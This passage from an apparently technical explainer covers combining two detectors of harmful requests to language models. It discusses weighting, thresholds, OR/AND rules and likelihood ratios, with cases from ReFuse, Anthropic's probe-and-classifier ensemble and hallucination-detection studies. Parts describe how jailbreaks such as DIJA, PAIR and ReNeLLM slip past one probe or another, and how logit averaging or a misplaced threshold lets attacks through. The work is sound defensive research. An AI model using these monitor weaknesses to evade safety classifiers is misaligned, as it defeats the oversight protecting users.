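If d1 is the larger separation, this sum beats the stronger detector only when d2/d1 exceeds √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1. The weaker detector therefore needs more than 41% of the stronger one's separation when the scores are uncorrelated, more than 61% at a correlation of 0.3, and more than 87% at 0.75.

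### A worked example

Suppose the stronger detector has a separation of 2.0 and the weaker one 1.5. If benign and harmful scores both follow normal curves with the same spread, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean gives a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger detector's harmful scores are centred 0.33 standard deviations below that threshold, so it catches 37% of harmful inputs.

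| Detector | Correlation | Separation | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger detector alone | n/a | 2.00 | 37% |
| Weaker detector alone | n/a | 1.50 | 20% |
| Fusion with the best weights | 0.3 | 2.21 | 45% |
| Fusion with equal weights | 0.3 | 2.17 | 44% |
| Fusion with the best weights | 0.75 | 2.00 | 37% |
| Fusion with equal weights | 0.75 | 1.87 | 32% |

At a correlation of 0.3, fusion with the best weights catches about eight more harmful inputs per hundred than the stronger detector alone, and equal weights lose fewer than two of those eight. At 0.75, the best weight for the weaker detector is zero, because its 1.5 is 0.75 times the stronger detector's 2.0. Equal weights then catch about five fewer per hundred than the stronger detector alone. In this example, equal weights match the stronger detector at a correlation of 0.53.

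A similar pattern appears when medical diagnostic measurements are combined. In a simulation in *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, the gain in AUROC from a linear combination shrank as the correlation rose and diminished at 0.7 and above. But 0.7 is not a general cut-off, because the gain also depends on the ratio of the two separations. For example, two detectors that each have a separation of 2.0 still reach 2.14 together at a correlation of 0.75.

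Small correlations matter more when there are many detectors. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* modelled a panel of 40 markers for pancreatic cancer. Each marker had a true positive rate of 32% and a false positive rate of 5%, and seven positive markers counted as a positive result. At a panel false positive rate of 1%, independent markers detected at least 99% of cancers. An average correlation of 0.05 between markers lowered this to 94%, and 0.15 lowered it to 84%.

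### Why a high correlation calls for a negative weight

In the same example, a correlation above 0.75 makes the best weight for the weaker detector negative. At 0.9, the best weights for the stronger and weaker detectors are in the ratio 0.65 to −0.30, so a higher score from the weaker detector makes an input look more benign.

Among inputs that score 2 on the stronger detector, benign ones average 1.8 on the weaker detector, because whatever raised one score by chance usually raised the other too. Harmful ones average only 1.5, so among these inputs a lower score from the weaker detector is evidence of harm. Subtracting part of the weaker score removes some of the noise that the two detectors share. In theory, this raises the separation from 2.00 to 2.12.

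This is a poor basis for a safety system because it relies on future attacks raising both scores in the same proportions as the harmful examples used for the estimate. DIJA mostly raises ReFuse's response score and not its prompt score, so a negative response weight would push DIJA prompts towards acceptance. ReFuse and DUO restrict their weights to between 0 and 1. Javid and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, using the stronger detector alone is best in such a case.

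A negative correlation has the opposite effect, and can make a detector worth adding even if it is useless on its own. If the weaker detector has no separation but its correlation with the stronger one is −0.5, the best fusion raises the separation from 2.00 to 2.31. The weaker score tends to be low when noise makes the stronger one high, so adding the two cancels some of the noise.

### How accurate the formula is

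DUO tests the formula directly, although on images rather than language. It detects images unlike those a diffusion model was trained on, so familiar images stand in for benign inputs. One of its scores is the model's error when removing noise from an image. The other measures how strongly the model's intermediate features respond to small changes in the input.

Javid and colleagues measured both separations and the correlation for 14 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections. They then predicted the AUROC for every weight between 0 and 1, using AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The predictions differed from the measured values by about 0.037 on average. In one pair, reconstruction error ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones, but giving it a moderate weight improved the fused detector, which they attribute to a negative correlation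 between the scores.

An error of 0.037 is large compared with most gains from fusion. In the worked example, the best weights at a correlation of 0.3 raise the AUROC by 0.020, from 0.921 to 0.941. Part of the prediction error may be the same at every weight, and that part would cancel when two weights are compared. Even so, the formula is better suited to ruling out a redundant second view than to predicting a small improvement.

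The proof uses only the detectors' two mean scores on harmful inputs and the means, variances and correlation of their scores on benign inputs, so it does not require normal distributions. Converting the result to error rates requires much more information, including how widely the harmful scores are spread. If the stronger detector's harmful scores were spread twice as widely as its benign scores, it would catch 43% of harmful inputs at the same threshold instead of 37%, with no change in its separation.

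The scores in ReFuse are far from normally distributed. Most of the response probe's scores on benign requests are almost zero, so a few high scores account for almost all of the variance and would also dominate the correlation. Logits are a better starting point for this calculation because they avoid the flattening at the ends of the sigmoid.

If harmful scores have different variances or a different correlation from benign scores, the weights that maximise d may not maximise AUROC. For normally distributed scores, the weights that maximise AUROC depend on the sum of the benign and harmful covariance matrices. In the gastric-emptying simulation, linear combinations became less effective as these two matrices grew more different.

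An operator who can tolerate only a few false positives may want to directly optimise the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is low. *Biomarker selection for medical diagnosis* does this with the partial area under the curve, which covers only a chosen range of false positive rates. Even for two markers with known normal distributions, it searches a million candidates to find the best weights.

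Developers can sometimes tell from how the detectors work, before measuring any correlation, that a second score is likely to help. Javid and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which familiar images lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar ones lie halfway between. Heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the model predicts a point near the middle. It therefore reconstructs the unfamiliar images more accurately than the familiar ones, and reconstruction error fails as a detector. But the model is also most uncertain near the middle, which makes its output more sensitive to small changes there. Because the unfamiliar images lie in that region, a score that measures this sensitivity can detect them even though reconstruction error misses them.

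### Why a single correlation misleads when attacks differ

The formula summarises all harmful inputs by one pair of averages, which works poorly when some attacks are visible in one view and others only in another. Suppose half of the attacks raise the prompt score by 4 standard deviations and leave the response score unchanged, while the other half raise the response score by 3 and leave the prompt score unchanged. The average separations are again 2.0 and 1.5. Suppose also that the two scores have a correlation of 0.75 among benign inputs and within each kind of attack.

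Adding the response detector with an OR rule raises the share of attacks caught from 48% to 79%, although according to the formula it adds nothing. The prompt detector alone, at a false positive rate of 1%, catches 95% of the attacks visible in the prompt and 1% of the others. The OR rule, which rejects an input when either score exceeds 2.58, catches 92% of the attacks visible in the prompt and 66% of those visible in the response, with a false positive rate below 1%.

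The formula correctly predicts that a plain sum will not help here. Adding the two scores with equal weights catches only 33% of the attacks, because the uninformative score adds noise to the informative one in every case. But a different rule might make use of the second view, so the formula can't rule that view out.

The correlation between the two scores also depends on which inputs the operator includes. In this example, it is 0.75 among benign inputs, −0.56 across all attacks, and exactly zero over a data set with equal numbers of benign and harmful inputs. It is negative across all attacks because each attack raises only one of the scores, although the scores still rise and fall together within each kind of attack.

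ReFuse shows a real example of this mixture. Hazimeh and colleagues tested each probe alone and an OR rule, so subtraction gives the overlap between the probes. The table counts attempts on LLaDA-8B-Instruct that would have produced a harmful answer without the probes. Its last row shows how many would get past both probes if their misses were independent within each attack.

| Outcome | PAIR | ReNeLLM | DIJA |
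|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt probe stops the attempt | 28.3% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Only the response probe stops the attempt | 0.0% | 4.4% | 57.1% |
| The attempt succeeds against both | 1.7% | 18.9% | 6.3% |
| Expected success against both if misses were independent | 0.5% | 9.2% | 4.1% |

The probes complement each other mainly across attack methods rather than within one. Within ReNeLLM, both probes miss the same attempt about twice as often as they would if their misses were independent. Within DIJA, the prompt probe misses every successful attempt that the response probe misses.

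The benefit of the response probe therefore depends on the mix of attacks in the test. The probe would look worthless in a test with only PAIR prompts and indispensable in one with only DIJA prompts. An operator needs to estimate the benefit separately for each kind of attack and judge how common each kind will be.

### What to measure first

The most direct measurement is the number of attacks that only one view catches. The count is fair only if both detectors have the same false positive rate. Lowering the first detector's threshold might catch some of the attacks that only the second view catches, and may produce fewer false positives than adding a detector. The useful comparison is therefore with a single detector that has the same false positive rate as the combination.

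Joint misses, the attacks that both detectors miss, show how much room is left for improvement. An OR rule can't catch any of them unless the operator lowers a threshold, although a fused score may catch an attack that scores just below both thresholds. If joint misses make up most of the failures on an important attack, as they do for ReNeLLM on Dream-7B, a third view or better training data is likely to help more than a new way of combining the same two scores.

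A similar count on benign inputs shows how many false positives the two views share. Fusion can't easily correct the error when a harmless request scores high in both views. If it scores high in only one, a low score from the other can pull the fused score below the threshold, whereas an OR rule would still reject the request. On ARC-C, a set of school science questions, ReFuse's prompt probe rejected 1.11% of the questions and its response probe rejected 0.56%. The OR rule rejected 1.67%, exactly the sum of the two, so the probes had no false positives in common.

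These percentages correspond to about three questions in total, too few to establish how often false positives overlap. At a false positive rate of 1%, 1,000 benign inputs give each detector only about ten false positives, so measuring the overlap requires a much larger set of inputs than comparing which attacks the detectors catch.

The last measurement is the Spearman rank correlation between the two views' scores, computed separately within the benign and harmful classes. It correlates the scores' ranks instead of their values. Applying the sigmoid does not change the ranks, so probabilities and logits have the same rank correlation. If the scores are normally distributed, the rank correlation is within 0.02 of the ordinary correlation that the formula uses, but for skewed scores the two can differ widely.

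Correlating two detectors' scores over benign and harmful inputs together is misleading because any two working detectors give higher scores to harmful inputs. For example, detectors with separations of 2.0 and 1.5 that are independent within each class still have a correlation of 0.42 over equal numbers of benign and harmful inputs, entirely because both separate the two classes.

The distinction also explains an apparent contradiction in the medical literature. In *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, raising the correlation between two predictors from −0.2 to 0.4 increased the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.68. That simulation fixed the predictors' distributions in the whole population and the effect of each predictor after adjusting for the other, so a higher correlation also moved the two classes further apart on each predictor. The separation formula instead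 fixes how far apart the classes are on each score, so a higher correlation usually leaves less to gain from fusion.

### Anthropic's ensemble experiment

Cunningham and colleagues compared a pair of detectors that read different representations with a pair in which both read text. They tested both pairs on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the detectors' training data.

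The experiment used three exchange classifiers. The first was a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected. The other two were separate language models that read the text. One was a small classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was an extra-small classifier about a third of its size. For each pair, Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the logits. They set the threshold for each detector and each combination so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

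Combining the probe with the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, substantially below that of either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though it took more compute. The rank correlation between the probe and the small classifier was also lower than that between the two text classifiers. The researchers conclude that the probe uses signals that complement the text classifier, although both learned from the same kind of data.

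This agrees with the theory, but the pairs also differ in how accurate the partner is. The probe alone performed better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one. The formula predicts a larger gain from a stronger partner even if the correlation stays the same. Separating the two explanations would require another text classifier as accurate as the probe.

This experiment also measured correlation on jailbreak attempts, whereas the formula uses the correlation on benign inputs. Some attempts are more openly harmful than others, which should raise the correlation between any two competent detectors. The two pairs can still be compared because both were tested on the same attempts, but their correlations can't be used directly in the formula. They also don't measure shared false positives. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the small classifier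 did, and a threshold set on general conversations would not correct that difference.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it, so both combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights were nearly optimal. This also fits the formula, which gives equally strong detectors equal weights whatever their correlation.

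Few attacks succeeded, which limits the precision of the comparison. The probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, or roughly 100 exchanges if the rate covers the whole test set. The better combinations let fewer through, so they may differ from each other by a few dozen exchanges. Many of these could be variations on one red-teamer's strategy.

### When ensembles improve hallucination detection

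A larger set of comparisons comes from detectors of hallucinations, the fluent but false statements language models sometimes produce. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers to combine several estimates of a model's uncertainty about its answer. No one was trying to evade these detectors, so the results are evidence about whether the estimates complement each other, but not about whether combining them resists attack.

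The scores came from three main sources. White-box scores used the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens. Black-box scores used only text, and most of them measured how well the answer agreed with ten other answers to the same prompt. The third group came from a language model that judged whether the answer was correct. Long answers had their own scores, which rated each claim separately.

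The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with nine data sets of short questions, long factual answers and programming tasks. Chauhan and colleagues randomly split each data set 25 times, using 70% of the examples for training and 30% for testing. They used AUROC to compare the best trained ensemble with the best individual score. Merging the two programming sets left 32 combinations of model and data set.

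The ensemble won in 30 of the 32 comparisons. The exceptions were one set of mathematics questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where its AUROC was 0.85 against 0.86 for the best individual score, and one set of factual questions on GPT-4o mini, where both had 0.78. Chauhan and colleagues picked the best individual score using the test results, which an operator could not do, and this made it harder for the ensemble to win. But the ensemble's figure also came from the best of four ways of combining the scores. The 32 results are not independent, since all four models answered the same questions.

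Chauhan and colleagues then trained each ensemble on one data set and tested it on another from the same field, such as a second collection of mathematics problems. The ensemble beat the best individual score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of an ensemble trained on the target data set. This suggests that the relationships between scores can carry over to similar data, but the researchers did not test transfer between fields, such as mathematics and factual questions. The change is larger for ReFuse's probes, from plainly worded requests to disguised ones.

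The restricted ensembles are the most relevant test of the theory. On the five sets of short questions, the researchers trained some ensembles with only black-box scores and others with only white-box scores from a single answer. The average gains in the table are calculated from the researchers' AUROC figures for the 20 combinations of model and data.

| Scores in the ensemble | Wins over the best individual score of the same kind | Average gain in AUROC |
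|---|---|---|
| All scores | 18 of 20 | 0.031 |
| Black-box only | 19 of 20 | 0.028 |
| White-box only | 11 of 20 | 0.007 |

All six white-box scores summarise the same token probabilities. They include the probability of the whole answer, the lowest token probability and the average uncertainty per token. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that these scores lack the diversity an ensemble needs. The black-box scores compare answers in more varied ways, including exact wording, similarity of meaning and logical contradiction. By this account, adding another calculation on the same signal helps less than adding a different kind of evidence, as the formula predicts for highly correlated scores.

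The white-box ensembles won in eight of ten cases on the GPT models but only three of ten on the Gemini models, although the six calculations were the same. Low diversity alone does not obviously explain this difference. Some of the Gemini scores contained little information to combine. On one set of factual questions, the best white-box score for Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.542, barely above chance. An ensemble can perform poorly because its scores are weak or because they are redundant, and a count of wins is not enough to tell which.

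Comparisons between rows of the table also need some caution. On one set of questions, the best black-box score for Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.828, while the best of all the scores had 0.818. The full set includes the black-box scores, so its best AUROC should be at least as high on identical data. The conditions therefore probably differed. The wins within each row are more reliable than the difference of 0.003 between the full and black-box ensembles.

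## Choosing the rule that combines the scores

The choice of rule matters most when the views disagree or when both scores are middling. If both scores are clearly high or clearly low, almost every rule gives the same decision. Complex rules can capture how the two detectors' scores vary together more closely than simple rules can, but they need more labelled examples and their failures are harder to predict.

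### OR, AND and the maximum

The OR rule rejects a request if p₁ ≥ τ₁ or p₂ ≥ τ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and τ₁ and τ₂ are their thresholds. An operator can set both thresholds using benign requests alone, so the rule is practical when harmful examples are scarce. However, it can raise the false positive rate. Two detectors that each flag 1% of benign requests flag between 1% and 2% together, depending on how much their false positives overlap. The rule also accepts requests that score just below both thresholds.

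The AND rule rejects a request only if both scores reach their thresholds. It never produces more false positives than either detector alone, but an attack gets through if either detector misses it. The rule's results in ReFuse can be calculated from the figures that Hazimeh and colleagues give for the two probes and the OR rule. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, DIJA would succeed 63.4% of the time, ReNeLLM 43.9% and PAIR 30.0%, in each case at least as often as against the weaker probe. But the rule would add no refusals on XSTest beyond the model's own.

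AND is better suited to pairing a sensitive detector with a more precise one that can check its alarms. In TrajGuard, a language model checks the alarms raised by the hidden-state score.

The maximum rule compares s = max(p₁, p₂) with a single threshold. It makes the same decisions as an OR rule with equal thresholds, but it also gives a graded score, so an operator can calculate an AUROC. The two scores must be on the same scale. Suppose 1% of benign requests score above 0.2 on the first detector and above 0.9 on the second. With a shared threshold of 0.9, the first detector has almost no influence. Replacing each score with the share of benign requests that score below it on the same detector fixes this, and again requires no harmful examples.

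Detectors that follow a response as the model writes it also take a maximum over time. Anthropic's classifiers stop a response if the score crosses the threshold at any point, so one spurious spike could stop it. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training. Attacks succeeded least often with windows of about that length. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

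### Averaging sigmoid scores

ReFuse compares a weighted mean of its two sigmoid scores with one threshold:

s = λp_P + (1 − λ)p_R, reject if s ≥ τ

Here p_P is the prompt score, p_R is the response score and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Hazimeh and colleagues chose the rule's only two parameters using about 205 labelled requests.

Under this rule, the score required from one view depends on the other view's score. With λ = 0.6 and τ = 0.3, the prompt score must reach 0.5 for a rejection if the response score is 0, and the response score must reach 0.75 if the prompt score is 0. Two scores of 0.3 are also enough, so the rule can reject when both scores are below the thresholds of an OR rule set at 0.5 and 0.75.

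This advantage disappears when the scores saturate, meaning nearly all are close to 0 or 1. The fused score then has only four possible values, and the rule becomes a vote. The table shows the decisions for λ = 0.6.

| Prompt score | Response score | Fused score | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
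| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The rule acts as OR at a threshold of 0.3 and as AND at 0.7. At 0.5 it follows the prompt probe and ignores the response probe. In general, for a threshold above 0 and no higher than 1:

- If τ is at most min(λ, 1 − λ), either view can cause a rejection, as under OR.
- If τ is greater than max(λ, 1 − λ), a rejection requires both views, as under AND.
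- If τ lies between these limits, the decision follows the view with the larger weight.

An operator can easily end up in the range between the limits by accident. If the response probe has 40% of the weight and the threshold stays at 0.5, the response probe has no influence when scores are saturated. A DIJA prompt that scores 0 on the prompt probe and 1 on the response probe averages 0.4 and passes. Equal weights remove this range, but a threshold of exactly 0.5 can still miss harmful requests. Scores of 0.0001 and 0.99 average 0.495, so the request passes even though one probe rates it as almost certainly harmful. For the average to act as an OR in practice, the threshold has to be somewhat below the smaller weight.

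ReFuse's response scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, but some must fall in between, because its weighted mean rejects some ReNeLLM attempts that the OR rule accepts. That could not happen if every score were exactly 0 or 1.

### Averaging logits

Anthropic's system averages the logits z instead:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The production version gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the text classifier 0.45. Like ReFuse's rule, it needs only a weight and a threshold, but it treats extreme scores very differently. Averaging two logits equally is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. A score of 0.99 means the odds are 99 to 1 that the request is harmful, and a score of 0.0001 means they are 1 to 9,999. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1 to 10, which is a score of 0.09.

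| The two scores | Mean of the scores | Mean of the logits, as a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 and 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.0001 and 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 and 0.9999 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Lowering one score from 0.05 to 0.0001 hardly changes the mean score, but it moves the logit average from a probable rejection to a clear acceptance. A very confident "safe" score can therefore outweigh the other view when logits are averaged. ReFuse averages sigmoid scores, so a low score in one view cannot cancel the other view's contribution. If the prompt score is 0.99 and λ is 0.5, the fused score is at least 0.495, whatever the response score.

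A confident score should have this much influence only if the confidence is justified. A score of 0.0001 means that only one such request in 10,000 should be harmful. The 2,048 examples used to develop a probe are too few to check that rate, and disguised requests differ from its training data. An attack that one view scores far too low can therefore pass under logit averaging, even if the other view detects it. An operator can reduce this risk by capping the logits before averaging them. With caps at −4 and 4, scores of 0.0001 and 0.99 combine to 0.50 instead of 0.09.

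Combining logits has an advantage over combining sigmoid scores when an operator can tolerate very few false positives. Lowering the false positive rate requires a higher threshold. If the sigmoid scores are saturated near 0 or 1, a threshold above the larger weight acts as an AND rule, so both views must score high to trigger a flag. With logits, one very confident view can still trigger a flag. For example, logits of 12 and −2 average 5, which corresponds to a score of 0.993, while the mean of the two sigmoid scores is 0.56. This matters for Anthropic's classifiers, which have to work at a very low false positive rate.

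The log scale is also easier to model. In a doctoral thesis on biometric fusion, Poh (2006) calls probabilities and log-likelihood ratios equivalent in theory but finds the log form much more useful in practice because its distribution is easier to approximate. However, Kittler and colleagues got their best results by adding probabilities. Neither Hazimeh and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues report comparing sigmoid and logit averaging on the same pair of detectors, so the choice depends mainly on how much an operator trusts the extreme scores.

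### Why the likelihood ratio is optimal

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a pair of scores is among harmful requests than among benign ones:

Λ(p₁, p₂) = f(p₁, p₂ | harmful) / f(p₁, p₂ | benign)

The rule rejects a request if Λ reaches a threshold. A theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson implies that no other rule based on the same two scores has a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate. The invented figures below show why.

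| Pair of scores | Share of harmful requests | Share of benign requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| Both middling | 15% | 0.3% | 50 |
| Only the response score high | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |
| Only the prompt score high | 10% | 1.0% | 10 |
| All other pairs | 15% | 98.1% | 0.15 |

Rejecting a row adds its share of benign requests to the false positive rate and its share of harmful requests to the detection rate. The operator therefore catches the most harmful requests by rejecting the rows with the highest ratios of harmful share to benign share until the false positive rate reaches its limit. With a limit of 0.9%, the top three rows catch 75% of harmful requests. Replacing any of them with a lower row would catch fewer harmful requests for the same number of false positives. An OR rule that rejects every pair with a high score catches only 70%, with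 a false positive rate of 1.6%, because it misses the middling pairs and rejects pairs for high prompt scores, which are less informative.

The theorem assumes that the operator knows both joint distributions. In practice the operator has to estimate them, which takes a lot of data. Dividing each of two scores into ten bands gives 100 combinations per class, and very few benign requests fall in the high-score combinations, which matter most.

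Biometrics researchers have nevertheless made the method work. Nandakumar's *Multibiometric Systems* bases a method for fusing match scores on the theorem. *Likelihood ratio based biometric score fusion* (2008) describes a similar approach that can handle correlated scores, arbitrary scales and distributions, and differences in sample quality. It performed consistently well on three multibiometric databases compared with common methods that transform the scores or train a classifier on them.

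Attackers make the distribution of scores for harmful requests less stable than the distribution for ordinary users of a fingerprint scanner. The likelihood-ratio rule is optimal only for the mixture of attacks in the data used to estimate it. If that data contains no harmful request with a high response score and a low prompt score, the estimated ratio for such pairs will be close to zero, and the rule will let through a new attack that produces them. A weighted mean with positive weights doesn't have this problem, because a higher score in either view always raises the fused score.

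### What assuming independence costs

An operator can avoid estimating joint distributions by assuming that the two scores are independent within each class. The likelihood ratio is then a product, Λ = Λ₁(p₁) × Λ₂(p₂), and each factor can be estimated with data from only one detector. The same assumption justifies averaging the logits of two well-calibrated detectors. Each logit equals that detector's log-likelihood ratio plus a constant, so an equal-weight average ranks requests exactly as the true likelihood ratio does.

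Each detector's likelihood ratio can be estimated from a few points on its ROC curve. Suppose lowering a threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the true positive rate from 60% to 75% and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. Then 15% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones score between 0.7 and 0.9, so a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 15. *Robust Biometric Score Fusion by Naive Likelihood Ratio via Receiver Operating Characteristics* (Tao and Veldhuis, 2013) estimates the ratios from a limited number of such points and finds the estimates reliable and robust.

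The assumption fails when detectors make the same errors. For example, two detectors might each have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, but usually raise false alarms on the same benign requests.

| Verdicts | Harmful | Benign | True likelihood ratio | Ratio if assumed independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 60% | 4% | 15 | 196 |
| Only detector 1 flags | 10% | 1% | 10 | 4.4 |
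| Only detector 2 flags | 10% | 1% | 10 | 4.4 |
| Neither flags | 20% | 94% | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Assuming independence makes agreement between the detectors look far more informative than it is, and a lone alarm less informative. An operator who rejects requests at a likelihood ratio of 5 or more should reject after any alarm, and would catch 80% of harmful requests. If the operator wrongly assumes independence, they reject only when both detectors raise an alarm, and catch 60%. The extreme case is including the same detector twice, because the product then squares its likelihood ratio, turning 20 into 400.

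Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas*, give the exact correction for yes-or-no verdicts. For two detectors, with u = 1 for a flag and u = 0 otherwise, it is

log Λ = A₀ + A₁u₁ + A₂u₂ + A₁₂u₁u₂

If the verdicts are independent, A₁₂ is zero and the rule reduces to Chair and Varshney's weighted sum. In the example above, A₁ and A₂ are both 3.85 and A₁₂ is −3.44, so the second alarm adds only 0.41 to the total. With more detectors, the formula needs a term for every combination of them. Two detectors have four possible sets of verdicts, but ten have 1,024, and the operator needs the probability of each set among both harmful and benign inputs.

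Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the dependence with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. They build it from pairs of variables so that the form of dependence can differ from pair to pair. In simulations with three sensors, their rule performed significantly better than Chair and Varshney's, and the rule that assumed independence did worse than random guessing on highly correlated data. With correlated measurement noise, even their rule was only slightly better than guessing, so modelling the dependence can't make up for detectors that provide little information.

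The simulations are a warning about severe dependence, but they don't measure how much two language-model probes would lose. The copula method also assumes that the joint statistics stay the same, which is doubtful when attackers keep changing their methods. For only two detectors with yes-or-no verdicts, it is simpler to count how often each of the four combinations of verdicts occurs, but the benign sample must be large enough to include cases where both detectors raise a false alarm.

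### Logistic regression and tree models

A classifier can learn from labelled pairs of scores where to draw the boundary between harmful and benign requests, without estimating either distribution. Logistic regression fits

log[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the detectors' logits or standardized scores. A weighted mean of logits is a restricted version of this formula. Logistic regression also allows an offset, weights that don't add up to one, and negative weights.

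A weighted sum with learned weights can discount a redundant detector, unlike a rule that assumes the scores are independent. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread and correlation in both classes, its ideal weights are proportional to the best weights in the separation formula.

A straight boundary works poorly, however, when each attack raises only one of the scores. Adding max(z₁, z₂) as a third input would let the regression learn a rule closer to OR.

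The choice of examples matters as much as their number. On plainly worded requests like those used to train ReFuse's probes, both views usually give the correct answer, so many different weights fit the data almost equally well. These examples therefore provide little evidence about which view to trust when a disguised request makes them disagree. Large weights can also make the combined score overconfident when the data are this easy to separate. A penalty on large weights, which Chauhan and colleagues used, limits this problem.

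Tree models can learn more complicated boundaries. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the prompt score exceeds 0.4, and assigns a score to each resulting group. A random forest averages B trees trained on different random samples, s = (1/B)ΣTᵦ(z₁, z₂). Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

A tree can represent OR, AND, or a rule that uses the response probe only when the prompt score is in a certain range. This flexibility also lets it fit noise in the training data, so a higher harm score may lower the predicted risk in some ranges. Using sigmoid scores or logits makes little difference, because splits depend on the order of the scores rather than their spacing. But a tree gives the same output for every score beyond its last split, so it may not separate the highest scores finely enough for a very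 low false positive rate.

Missing scores are another practical problem, since a classifier trained on two scores can't directly use just one. When scores were missing, one fusion system in the biometric benchmark by Poh and colleagues averaged the normalized scores that were available.

Biometric experiments give some support for learned rules. *Studies of Biometric Fusion* (2006) reviews one in which a support vector machine, which also learns a boundary from examples, outperformed the sum of normalized face, fingerprint and signature scores. But the database had only 100 subjects and 50 artificial ones assembled from different people's measurements.

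### Four combiners compared on hallucinations

Chauhan and colleagues compared a weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting on the same hallucination scores. They trained each on increasing numbers of labelled answers and measured AUROC on held-out data. The table shows roughly how many labels each method had used when it stopped improving on short questions and programming tasks.

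| Combiner | Labels needed | Strongest results | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 100–200 | Matched the forest and regression on code | 0.80–0.86 on one set of mathematics problems, against 0.90 for the forest |
| Logistic regression | 100–300, up to 500 on some data sets | Competitive on all three kinds of task | Behind the forest where combining scores helped most |
| Random forest | 300–500 | 0.90 on the same mathematics problems with both Gemini models | Slower to reach its best performance |
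| Gradient boosting | 300–500 | Competitive on some short questions with 700 labels | 0.01–0.02 behind on code for three of the four models |

More data did not always help gradient boosting. For long answers about rivers, its AUROC on GPT-4o mini fell from 0.674 to 0.663 as the training set grew from about 100 answers to 350. Each answer contained about 32 separately labelled claims, so the larger set had more than 11,000 labels. On the same task with GPT-4o, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.677 for the weighted average, so averaging many trees can help where boosting does not.

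Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best balance between performance and stability. Training was worth the effort, since CoCoA, a fixed formula that combines token probabilities with agreement between answers, never performed best. The trained combinations were also well calibrated. In every setting, the best one's stated confidence differed from how often the answers were correct by no more than 0.06 on average.

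These label counts are only a rough guide for safety detectors. The ensembles combined up to 17 scores for short answers, so a linear rule for two views may need fewer labels. But 200 labelled requests may be enough to choose a weight and still include no benign request that scores near a very strict threshold.

### Matching the rule to the situation

The label counts below come from the hallucination study where they apply.

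| Situation | Rule to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only yes-or-no verdicts, and each view catches different attacks | OR with stricter thresholds | False positives add up |
| One sensitive detector and one precise detector that sees the same attacks | AND | An attack passes if either misses it |
| Graded scores but no harmful examples | Maximum, after ranking each score against benign requests | Two near misses pass |
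| Saturated scores, and each view has blind spots | Weighted mean of sigmoid scores, with τ below the smaller weight | A higher τ can turn the rule into AND or switch one view off |
| Reliable logits and a very low permitted false positive rate | Weighted mean of logits, with caps if extreme scores are doubtful | One confident "safe" score overrules the other view |
| A few known operating points and nearly independent errors | Likelihood ratio that assumes independence | Shared errors count twice |
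| 100–300 labelled examples that include disagreements | Logistic regression | A linear rule can't represent "either view is enough" |
| At least 500 labelled examples and clear signs of a non-linear pattern | Random forest | Overfitting and coarse scores at the extremes |
| Thousands of representative pairs of scores and a stable mix of attacks | Joint likelihood ratio | A new attack falls where the data had no harmful examples |

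## Setting the weight and the threshold

A fused detector has two settings, the weight of each view and the threshold for rejecting a request. ReFuse chose both by balancing misses against false positives on a small labelled set. Anthropic's researchers fixed the share of ordinary conversations that a detector may flag, then looked for the weight that let the fewest attacks through. In both cases the threshold is harder to set well than the weight, because measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of benign examples.

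### Two meanings of calibration

Calibrating a score means making it match a probability, so that about 80% of the requests that score 0.8 are harmful. Calibrating a detector can also mean choosing its operating point. Hazimeh and colleagues call ReFuse's decision calibrated in this second sense, since they tune only its weight and threshold.

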